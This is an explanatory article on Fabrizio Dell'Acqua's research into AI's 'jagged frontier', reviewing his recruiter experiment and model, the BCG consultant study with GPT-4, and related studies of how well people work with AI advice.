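# Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on AI's jagged frontier and the performance of knowledge workers

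## Who Dell'Acqua is and what he means by a jagged frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua is a researcher at Harvard Business School who runs experiments on how professionals perform when they work with artificial intelligence (AI). He is best known for the "jagged frontier", a phrase he and his co-authors introduced in 2023 to describe AI's uneven effect on skilled work. The same tool improves people's performance on one task and worsens it on another that looks no harder.

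Dell'Acqua studied economics at Bocconi University and London Business School, co-founded several technology ventures and took a doctorate in management at Columbia, according to a copy of his Harvard biography on Coursalytics (*Fabrizio Dell'Acqua*). Harvard's AI institute listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in March 2026, in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). His early papers include a 2020 article with Bo Cowgill and Sandra Matz on how activism over algorithmic fairness affects managers, and an experiment with Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski in which an AI agent replaced one member of a team playing a Nintendo game. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a study of recruiters, he argued that better AI can make people less careful. His best-known paper, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), came out as a working paper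 in September 2023 before it was published in a journal. In its experiment, consultants with GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, did better than those without it on one set of tasks and worse on another. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a study at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

### The definition

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "jagged frontier" for a pattern in which "AI assistance improves performance for some tasks but worsens it for others", even when the tasks belong to the same piece of work and seem about equally difficult. A task lies inside the frontier if people do it better with AI help than without, and outside if they do it worse. The frontier is jagged because it does not follow difficulty as people judge it, so a worker cannot simply hand over every task up to a certain level of difficulty and keep the rest.

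Suppose someone organising a school fair asks a chatbot for thirty possible names for the cake stall, and then asks it to add up the day's takings. Each seems like a five-minute job to the organiser. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors give a similar pair of examples. Idea generation was surprisingly easy for the models, but some of them got basic mathematics wrong, although it seems like something a machine should be good at. A 2023 chatbot would probably give the organiser better names than they could have thought of alone, but it might get the total wrong. That would leave them worse off than if they had added the takings correctly by hand.

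The definition depends on that comparison with what the organiser would have done alone, which a model's test score doesn't provide. An error that the organiser spots at once takes a few seconds to fix, but the same error spoils the accounts if it goes unnoticed. Which side of the frontier a task lies on therefore depends partly on who is using the model and how closely they check its work. This is easy to forget when picturing the frontier as a line around the technology, and the authors are not strict about it themselves. They also write of AI's "capability frontier", and they sorted the tasks for their experiment by testing beforehand what GPT-4 could do with them.

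The sorting does have one advantage. The authors chose the tasks by what the model could do, not by whether it helped people, so the finding that AI helps people inside the frontier is not true by definition. Consultants were also free to ignore GPT-4's answer, so they would not necessarily do worse on the task it tended to get wrong.

The boundary also moves. Dell'Acqua and his coauthors write that "any given task may move inside with the release of a new model". Their participants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so their findings about a particular task apply to that model and may well not hold for a later one.

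### Why workers cannot see the boundary in advance

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do things their developers didn't set out to make them do. Developers train them as general models, but they turn out to have specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine and law. Researchers dispute whether such abilities "emerge" in any technical sense. Dell'Acqua and colleagues set that dispute aside because users find the abilities unexpected either way, and the abilities grow quickly. Unlike someone who buys a spreadsheet program, someone who opens a chatbot doesn't know roughly what it is for.

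LLMs also directly help the people who do the work, and a writer or analyst needs no technical training to get a good result from one. Earlier studies had found gains in writing, programming and coming up with ideas. Dell'Acqua and his coauthors list this usefulness among the reasons the boundary is hard to see, but they don't fully explain why. Presumably, someone whose first five requests came back well done has little reason to doubt the sixth.

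LLMs also sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent and confident prose as true ones, and users find them believable. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors give the example of New York lawyers who submitted briefs citing six cases that did not exist. They add that developers give no guidance on how best to use the systems, so people learn by trial and error and by swapping tips on online forums.

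Plausible error seems the most serious of these obstacles. Workers who misjudge what a model can do would normally learn from the results, but if a wrong answer looks just like a right one, they learn nothing until somebody checks. They may also slip into over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when their own judgement would have given a better answer.

### How an experiment finds the boundary

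To learn which side of the frontier a task lies on, a researcher has to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Comparing consultants who already use AI with colleagues who don't is unreliable. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that early adopters are more often men and more confident with technology, so a difference in the quality of their work might come from the people rather than the tool. One person also can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

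A randomised experiment gets around both problems by letting chance decide who has the AI. The researchers assign each participant at random either to a treatment group, which works with AI, or to a control group, which works without it. With enough participants the groups will be alike on average in skill, experience and everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. The control group's average then stands in for what the treatment group would have done without AI, and the effect is a subtraction:

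effect of AI = average result with AI − average result in the control group

If a higher score means better work, a task is inside the frontier when AI's effect on the score is positive and outside it when the effect is negative. Scores will differ somewhat by chance even if AI has no effect, so researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call the result statistically significant if the answer is less than one time in twenty. In the consultant study, the researchers also checked whether chance had made the groups unbalanced, and found no significant differences in gender, native language, length of service, location or openness to technology.

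Preregistration guards against selective reporting. A researcher with ten measures of performance can usually find one that came out well and write the paper around it. Researchers who preregister a study record its design, measures and main analyses before they collect the data, so that others can later compare the plan with the paper. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this through the Open Science Framework, an online registry. They disclose in an endnote that their registration contained neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. This does little to weaken the evidence for the measured effects, since the researchers had fixed the groups, outcomes and main analyses beforehand. But the frontier is an interpretation of those effects, and the registration cannot show that the researchers had it in mind before they saw the results.

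A single experiment also shows only which of its own tasks fall inside or outside the frontier, for one model and one kind of worker. Researchers would need a great many experiments to map the whole frontier.

### How the phrase spread and shifted

Many people have taken up the word "jagged" since 2023, usually without the definition. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote two examples. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman of "artificial jagged intelligence", meaning models that make dramatic progress but still make mistakes with numbers or with counting the Rs in "strawberry". Andrej Karpathy, a leading developer of AI systems, advised users in 2024 to give LLMs the tasks they are good at and to watch for "jagged edges". In 2025 he added that because developers now train models partly by rewarding them for answers that a program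 can verify, the models' abilities "spike" in and around the fields where such checking is possible.

Pichai and Karpathy are describing what models can do by themselves. Researchers can test such a claim by giving a model a wide range of tasks and marking its answers, without involving human workers. Dell'Acqua's claim is different, and neither implies the other. People who know a very uneven model's gaps may come to no harm from using it, while a perfectly even model that was slightly worse than its users at everything would lower the quality of all their work if they copied its answers. Still, people have used the term in this looser sense, about models alone, more or less from the start. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite both men as acknowledging AI's jaggedness, and MIT CISR, a research centre that hosted a talk by Dell'Acqua, summarises his subject as a "jagged frontier" of generative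 AI capabilities.

An essay by co-author Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), illustrates the difference between the two senses. Mollick called Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He wrote that it was still jagged, but that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game that involved ringing bells. Mollick had to point out both faults because the model had not noticed them. Yet he also thought that the finished website would have taken people months to make. One person's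 trial without a control group proves little, but if he is right, the model was jagged in Pichai's sense even though the task was well inside the frontier in Dell'Acqua's sense.

The essay also says that the school fair example is out of date. At least in the strongest models, the typical fault is now a lapse of taste rather than a wrong total. Such lapses may be harder to catch, since nobody can check them by redoing the sum.

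### What he tells firms

In 2022 Dell'Acqua argued that algorithms would keep improving but that "they will not fully replace humans", who would stay involved and learn to work with them. His main recommendation was therefore that firms should maximise the combined performance of a person and an AI, and should not assume that the most accurate AI will achieve this. People who trust a very good system may put in less effort and follow its advice without checking it. He calls this "falling asleep at the wheel", and gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road because the self-driving car is doing so well.

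He acknowledges that the recommendation depends on the prediction, since combined performance becomes the relevant measure if AI mainly assists people. In a footnote he mentions some computer scientists' view that AI may eventually capture even workers' unwritten knowledge, and grants that human effort would then make no difference to the result. The evidence since then is mixed. The 2026 article cites research in which generative AI reduced both the employment and the earnings of freelancers in affected occupations, so replacement has already begun in some places. On the other hand, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month, and judged that AI probably could not yet run one consistently by itself. He stopped the trial before finding out, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make up for what the AI could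 not do.

Dell'Acqua advised managers in 2023, when the working paper on consultants was new. He told Meredith Somers, for MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, that managers must stay aware of the frontier, because even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which of their everyday tasks AI would do well. He said those who went wrong would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". He and his co-author Katherine Kellogg recommended an onboarding phase in which workers learn where the AI works well and where it does not, and get feedback on their performance.

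In a July 2025 interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?*, Dell'Acqua said that even experts find it very hard to know exactly which tasks an LLM will be especially good at. He put more weight on the habits of asking the right questions, validating the answers and pushing back. He also expected the larger gains to come only after firms reorganise their work, and noted that American manufacturers took thirty years to restructure production around electricity. He thought AI's short-term effect on learning might be negative.

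These pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. Managers are supposed to learn where the boundary is, but experts struggle to say, and each new model moves it. An onboarding phase can only teach workers about the model they have at the time. For anything else, they must rely on checking the AI's output, and Dell'Acqua argued in 2022 that people check less as the AI gets better.

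## A model and an experiment on recruiters: can better AI make people less careful?

Dell'Acqua's claim that people check less as AI gets better comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which combines a short mathematical model with an experiment on professional recruiters. In the model, a better machine could lead to worse decisions even if the person using it is perfectly rational. The experiment supports this much less firmly than most retellings suggest.

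### The model

A recruiter must hire or reject a candidate, who is good with probability p and bad otherwise. A machine sends a signal s between 0 and 1, and a high signal points to a good candidate. If the machine's precision is a, the probability density of the signal is a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and the mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1), for a bad one. When a = 1, all signals are equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the signal is useless. As a grows, good candidates' signals cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

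The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the candidate is good:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Making an effort always reveals the correct decision but subtracts C, which lies between 0 and 1/2, so its net value is 1 − C. Following the machine takes no effort, and its expected value is the chance of being right. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only if the updated probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the machine's signal is so strong that checking isn't worth the effort.

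Suppose that half of all candidates are good, that C = 0.1 and that a = 2. The updated probability then equals the signal. A signal of 0.8 means that the candidate is 80% likely to be good, which is below the 90% needed to hire without investigating, so the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. Now suppose the firm buys a better machine, with a = 2.74. The same signal means a 92% chance that the candidate is good, so the recruiter hires without investigating and is wrong about 8% of the time.

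On the other hand, the decisions that the recruiter already left unchecked become more reliable. To see which effect is larger, start with the machine alone, which is right 1 − (1/2)^a of the time when p = 1/2. That gives 75% for a = 2 and 85% for a of about 2.74. The recruiter rejects a candidate unchecked if the signal is below a threshold t:

t = 1 / (1 + ((1−C)/C)^(1/(a−1)))

A good candidate gets a signal that low with probability t^a. By symmetry, the recruiter hires a bad candidate without checking with the same probability, so the pair's error rate is t^a.

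| Cost of effort | Machine alone correct | Candidates the recruiter checks | Pair correct | Recruiter's payoff, net of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| C = 0.1 | 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| C = 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% | 0.79 |
| C = 0.3 | 85% | 20% | 92.9% | 0.87 |

If checking takes little effort, the better machine makes the recruiter and machine together slightly less accurate. It helps when checking takes a lot of effort, because the recruiter was already letting most candidates through unchecked. The recruiter's own payoff never falls, because the recruiter gives up checking only when the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy. But the firm doesn't benefit from the saved effort, and the accuracy it cares about can fall.

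Dell'Acqua concludes that the pair's accuracy is U-shaped in the machine's precision. It is perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter then checks everyone, and perfect again when the machine is infallible. With C = 0.1, accuracy is lowest when the machine is right a little over 85% of the time, and with C = 0.3, when it is right about 75% of the time. A firm would therefore need to know how burdensome its workers find effort to tell whether an upgrade would help.

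The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which implies that recruiters decide best with no AI at all. The assumption also yields Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that people who underrate the AI make better decisions than people who judge it correctly, because unnecessary checking can never do harm. He grants that real effort is imperfect, and says the curve would then be J-shaped.

### The experiment

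Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates, to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job should get an interview. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that measured each respondent's mathematical ability. Because he told the recruiters to judge candidates on mathematics alone, he could mark every decision right or wrong, which is rarely possible in studies of hiring. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

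The control group had no AI. The other recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The 75% and 85% AIs were based on algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, while the near-perfect one passed on the true answer. Everyone assessed four applications without AI and then eight under their assigned condition, with feedback after each decision. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. They had to click buttons to reveal parts of each CV, so Dell'Acqua could count their clicks as well as time them. They also rated their confidence in each decision, and he combined accuracy and confidence into a 10-point score that gave the most credit for being confidently right.

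| Group | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Near-perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

(The figures for the AI groups adjust for recruiters' characteristics.)

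The headline finding is that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. They were right one percentage point more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p ≈ 0.5). On the confidence-weighted score the result is borderline, with p between 0.05 and 0.06 depending on which characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures, so he did not choose the second after seeing the results. Still, the evidence that the weaker AI led to better interview decisions is very thin. The weaker AI may have made recruiters more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

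The result for time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds, or 50%, longer on each application than the control group. They did not click significantly more often, so they were not uncovering much more information, and it is unclear how they used the extra time. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so by this measure the better AI did not make people less careful. Dell'Acqua could reply that people who have advice to weigh as well as a CV to read should need more time, so an unchanged time already means less attention to the CV. That is a fair point, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

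It is also odd that recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI only 53% of the time. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time would agree with that AI on about 61% of candidates without ever seeing its advice, if the two made their mistakes independently. Perhaps recruiters went out of their way to disagree with an AI they had heard was mediocre.

According to Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters drove the effect. Among recruiters who reported considerable experience, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points over the control group and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0 point. The rest gained more from the 85% AI (2.5 points) than from the 75% AI (0.4 points). He suggests that experts are more willing to disagree with an AI and have more to add when they do. The same willingness worked against them when the AI was nearly perfect. They gained 10.9 points from it, while less experienced recruiters gained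 16.8. This explanation is plausible, but only about 50 of the recruiters in the analysis were less experienced, and most of these differences are well within the margin of error.

There is less support for the paper's claim that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. Their advantage over the control group was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

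### Were the recruiters really asleep?

The blogger Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters using the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed all its recommendations. Recruiters using the 75% AI did not improve on its accuracy. Collins thinks the recruiters relied on the AI too little, and that a firm should remove them from a simple prediction task like this one.

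This objection also counts against the model. A recruiter in the model overrules the machine only after finding out the truth, so the pair can never do worse than the machine alone. Real recruiters working unaided were right less often than either algorithm, and when they overruled the 85% AI, they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI did this too, and ended up no more accurate than the 85% AI would have been by itself. A J-shaped curve doesn't fit the results either, because it would dip below its starting point before rising, and no group with AI did worse than the group without. Relying on the AI too much may have lowered these recruiters' accuracy, but relying on it too little lowered it far more.

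Dell'Acqua wants people to stay involved because applicants can tailor a CV to get past an algorithm, and a recruiter may know things that a firm's data don't contain. But the experiment asked recruiters to predict a single test score, and the algorithms were better at that.

Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions, which said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that people react differently to 75% and 85%, and suspects that they may have reacted to the words instead. If so, a firm could keep its best AI and describe it more cautiously. He would like to see the experiment repeated with the words and numbers mixed. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear but is more optimistic about the difference in time, which reflects effort, although that may also be a response to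 the wording.

Popular accounts overstate the paper's findings. In the book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with high-quality AI scored about two points higher than the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant. According to an excerpt on Big Think, they "blindly followed the AI recommendations", but they rejected about a quarter of them.

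Dell'Acqua wavers a little on what firms should do. He writes that they may not want to use the best available AI to advise people, but he ultimately recommends "custom AI" designed to keep people attentive. He thinks that stronger incentives or more engaging tasks might also help. In the model, stronger incentives do help. Tripling the reward for a correct decision has the same effect as cutting C from 0.3 to 0.1, which with the 85% machine would raise the pair's accuracy from 92.9% to 98.4%. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a retrospective on the study, denies that he recommends simply using worse models. It suggests flagging borderline cases, or getting people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. It still cites the study as a 2022 working paper, as other economists did in August 2026, so the paper has apparently not been published in a journal.

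### Pairs against AI alone

The recruiters' results are typical in one respect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, which makes studies with different scales comparable.

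The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another with the same design, which involved classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The recruiters resemble the people who judged the hotel reviews.

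Most of that evidence predates chatbots. The same researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies of generative AI, and its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report that people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though only a small share of the results included a test of the AI alone. People also gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. This finding compares different experiments, so it doesn't prove that upgrading the AI would help any given group, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if people generally worked poorly with strong AI.

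Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic because researchers paid too little attention in the experiments to whether people could learn. They may be right in general. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback on their first eight decisions with AI, and they still went on to overrule an algorithm that was better than they were.

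### Does AI advice reduce effort?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) ran the best independent test in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each. Participants could search the web, so more effort could improve their answers. Those who saw the AI's assessment put in 9% to 11% less effort, whether measured by time, clicks on a search link or their own reports of using outside sources. Effort fell most when the AI was confident, and participants spent about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as uncertain.

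AI advice does crowd out effort, as Dell'Acqua predicted, but in this study it did little damage. The researchers estimate that the drop in effort made people's own judgement about a tenth of a percentage point less accurate overall, and nearly three points less accurate on the few statements that the AI confidently rated false. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI to 72.3% with it. Agarwal and colleagues call their effect on effort small compared with Dell'Acqua's, where the better AI cut time by nearly 40%. But that figure compares his two AI groups with each other. Agarwal and colleagues measured their effect against no AI, and by that measure Dell'Acqua's 85% AI cut time by only about 7%, which could easily be chance.

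Their participants would have done slightly better still by copying GPT-4o, which was right 73.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this shortfall mainly to overconfidence. People gave roughly the right weight to the AI's view but far too much to their own. Dell'Acqua's second theorem rules out such overconfidence by assuming that a person who makes an effort is always right.

Other recent experiments also find people using AI too little:

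- In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI help raised accuracy by 21 points even though people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Giving it the proper weight would have added another 2.6 points with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.
- *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes people overriding an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time.
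- Gor (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that people answering questions with an AI beat both people and AI alone, but missed 3.7% of their chances to benefit from a correct suggestion and were misled in 1.5% of cases.

The evidence is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which the AI was unsure. Help from the AI raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong, though people still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

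If people misjudge when to overrule an AI, keeping them alert will not help much, and dividing the work between them and the AI may be a better remedy than Dell'Acqua's idea of an AI that keeps them attentive. Agarwal and colleagues got their best results, 74.9%, by letting the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and passing the rest to people along with its assessment. Hiding the assessment from them made almost no difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers a design in which the person and the AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers. According to its model, taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

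Nobody seems to have repeated Dell'Acqua's central comparison on recruiters, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if their participants saw assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, instead of GPT-4o's. With web search, the new model is right 86.4% of the time by itself, and they predict that people's accuracy with its help would rise from 74.1% to 83.0%. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability just as they did before. On that assumption, people would be more accurate with the better AI, but they would score more than three points below the new model alone, whereas people using GPT-4o were about level with GPT-4o alone.

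A newer model, in Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), suggests when the opposite might happen. Workers in this model divide limited time among many projects, and better AI always raises their total output if they judge its ability correctly. Output can fall only if they overrate the AI and cut their effort too far. In Dell'Acqua's model, accuracy can fall even when the recruiter judges the AI correctly. The results differ because Qi and Wang's workers put the time they save into other projects, while Dell'Acqua's recruiter keeps it. The difference between judging AI correctly and overrating it matters outside the laboratory. Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how accurate their AI was, but people who open a chatbot have no such figure for their task, and neither did the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answers in his next experiment.

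## The experiment with 758 consultants: gains on some tasks, errors on another

In spring 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, invited its consultants around the world to spend five hours on an experiment with GPT-4. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 852 signed up and 758 finished, about 7% of the firm's consultants in non-managerial roles. BCG collected the data, and Dell'Acqua's team, which included three people from the firm, advised on the design and analyzed the results.

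### The two sets of tasks

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to develop a new product and 373 to work on a business case. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave a baseline score. They then worked in one of three randomly assigned groups: the control group, GPT only, or GPT + overview, whose members also received videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 well. Good work earned recognition that counted towards bonuses.

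The consultants assigned to product development had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions as if they worked for a footwear company. They listed ten ideas for a shoe in a neglected market, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a long article about the process. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such questions from simple prompts.

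The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional company with three brands: Man, Woman and Kids. Consultants had up to an hour to write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to raise revenue, and how to improve that brand. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and a set of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete and pointed to one brand, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant and led to a different answer. To take an invented example, a brand's sales might look strong until a manager mentions that most of them came from a discount that has since ended.

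According to the HBS AI Institute, GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. A consultant who pasted everything into the chat would probably get a well-argued recommendation for the wrong brand. The researchers intended this and revised the case several times to achieve it. They acknowledge in the 2023 working paper that it was difficult to design a task on which consultants would consistently beat the AI.

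### Inside the frontier: more, faster and better

On the shoe questions, consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure. The control group answered 82% of the questions, compared with 91% for the GPT-only group and 93% for the GPT + overview group, an average relative gain of 12.2%. Nobody could leave early, so the researchers timed how long people took to reach the last question. The control group took 84 minutes and the AI groups took 61 and 65, which was 25.1% less on average.

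The best-known result is the gain in quality, usually given as 40%. Dell'Acqua used that figure in 2023 in VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4*, and MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* still repeats it. The figure comes from the working paper, for which two people graded each answer. For the 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues used three MBA students to grade each answer, and the gains fell to 29.9% for GPT only and 33.9% for GPT + overview. They also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and hired design students with experience in footwear, whom they call design experts.

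| Graders | Control group's average (out of 10) | Gain, GPT only | Gain, GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: BCG staff or MBA students | 4.10 | 1.56 (38.0%) | 1.75 (42.5%) |
| 2026: MBA students | 4.38 | 1.31 (29.9%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| Design students, all 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.61 (35.9%) | 1.75 (38.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 7.10 | 1.22 (17.1%) | 1.35 (19.0%) |
| Design students, creativity of single ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 (11.7%) | 0.57 (14.0%) |

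The percentages exaggerate some of these differences. The gain in points was nearly as large when GPT-4 graded the answers as when the MBA students did, but GPT-4 gave higher scores, so the gain was a smaller percentage of the starting score. A comparison that doesn't depend on the scale is more informative, and it also shows a very large effect. The article's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the GPT only group would have a higher quality score than one from the control group about 93% of the time. For the GPT + overview group, the figure is 98%.

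Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that the agreement between different kinds of graders is strong evidence that AI-generated text did not fool them. But all the graders read the same fluent prose, which could have impressed them all. When the design students rated each shoe idea separately, for creativity alone and ignoring spelling and grammar, the gain was about a third as large in points. Part of GPT-4's contribution was probably presentation, although a one-line idea also leaves less room for improvement than a memo does.

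The researchers also measured how close the shoe ideas were in meaning, and found less variety among consultants who had GPT-4 than among those who did not. Ideas from 100 separate ChatGPT sessions with no human involved were the most alike. This similarity is a concern for a firm that wants a hundred different ideas, though it may not matter to one that wants a single good idea from each employee.

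The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, concluded that people did best when they did not try to improve what GPT-4 had written. The working paper offers some support for this. Most people's answers were close to word-for-word copies, and those who copied more scored higher. However, the trend line in that analysis starts at about 7.5 out of 10, whereas the human graders gave AI users less than 6 on average. The scores therefore seem to come from GPT-4, which may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own.

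### Did weaker consultants gain more?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the AI users into two halves by baseline score. In the 2023 version, the lower half scored 43% above their own baseline and the upper half 17% above theirs. The HBS AI Institute reports these gains as 31% and 11% for the 2026 version. The researchers suggest that AI may be "a significant equalizer" in skilled work.

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if AI had no equalising effect, because a baseline score reflects luck as well as skill. Consultants who scored low because they had a bad half-hour would probably do better next time, with or without AI, and those who scored high because they had a good one would probably do worse. The baseline only weakly predicted later performance in this experiment, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only 0.17 points higher on the main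 task.

Suppose that the two halves averaged 4.3 and 5.3 at baseline. Without AI, the gap would shrink to 0.17 points on the main task, with scores of about 4.3 and 4.5. If GPT-4 added 1.4 points to both, the lower half would score 33% above its baseline and the upper half 11% above. Those gains are almost the same as the published figures, even though AI helped both halves equally in this example.

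Regression to the mean, together with the lower half's smaller starting score, could therefore explain the whole difference. This example doesn't prove that it does, because the starting scores were chosen to fit and the 0.17 is an average over all three groups. To test for a real equalising effect, the researchers could compare the lower half of the AI users with the lower half of the control group, and do the same for the upper halves. Their chart shows only the AI users. In other studies they cite, AI helped mainly the less skilled among customer support workers, but mainly the stronger performers among small entrepreneurs in Kenya.

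### Outside the frontier: worse answers in better prose

On the Kleding case, 84.5% of the control group chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of the GPT-only group and 60.0% of the GPT + overview group. The two AI groups averaged 19 percentage points lower than the control group. In the abstract of their 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative fall is about 23%, the figure that the BCG Henderson Institute uses.

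The overview group did worst. In its account of the experiment, BCG says the overview covered GPT-4's limitations as well as how to prompt it, and calls the result puzzling. Perhaps the training made people trust GPT-4 more, but there may be nothing to explain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two AI groups about 8% of the time. The gap between the overview group and the control group is far too large to be chance, so a short warning evidently did not protect people.

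AI users also finished sooner. The control group spent 38 minutes on the case, the GPT only group 31 and the GPT + overview group 26. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' notes higher for coherence and persuasiveness, giving the two groups 6.9 and 7.3 out of 10, against 5.9 for the control group. After adjustment for consultants' characteristics, even notes written with AI that recommended the wrong brand scored about 7, while notes written without it that recommended the right one averaged 6. A chief executive who judged by the writing would therefore often have preferred the wrong advice, though the adjustment is rough because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong.

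Access to GPT-4 clearly caused more errors, but the experiment does not quite establish that these consultants "fell asleep at the wheel", as Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*. They may have spent less time on the task because they thought less, or because GPT-4 typed the note for them. The working paper describes those who did badly as tending to adopt GPT-4's output blindly, but its measure of copying comes from the shoe questions, where copying did no obvious harm. Most AI users still chose the right brand, although GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong one. Learning how GPT-4 caused the errors requires looking at the consultants' chat records.

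### Limits of the experiment

The 19-point fall comes from one task, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They call this an inherent limitation, but argue that even one such task shows how much relying too heavily on AI can harm people. The argument is fair, because the task shows that skilled people can do worse with AI on work much like their own. But one task can't show how common such tasks are, so the 19 points are not an estimate of the typical effect of using AI on hard problems.

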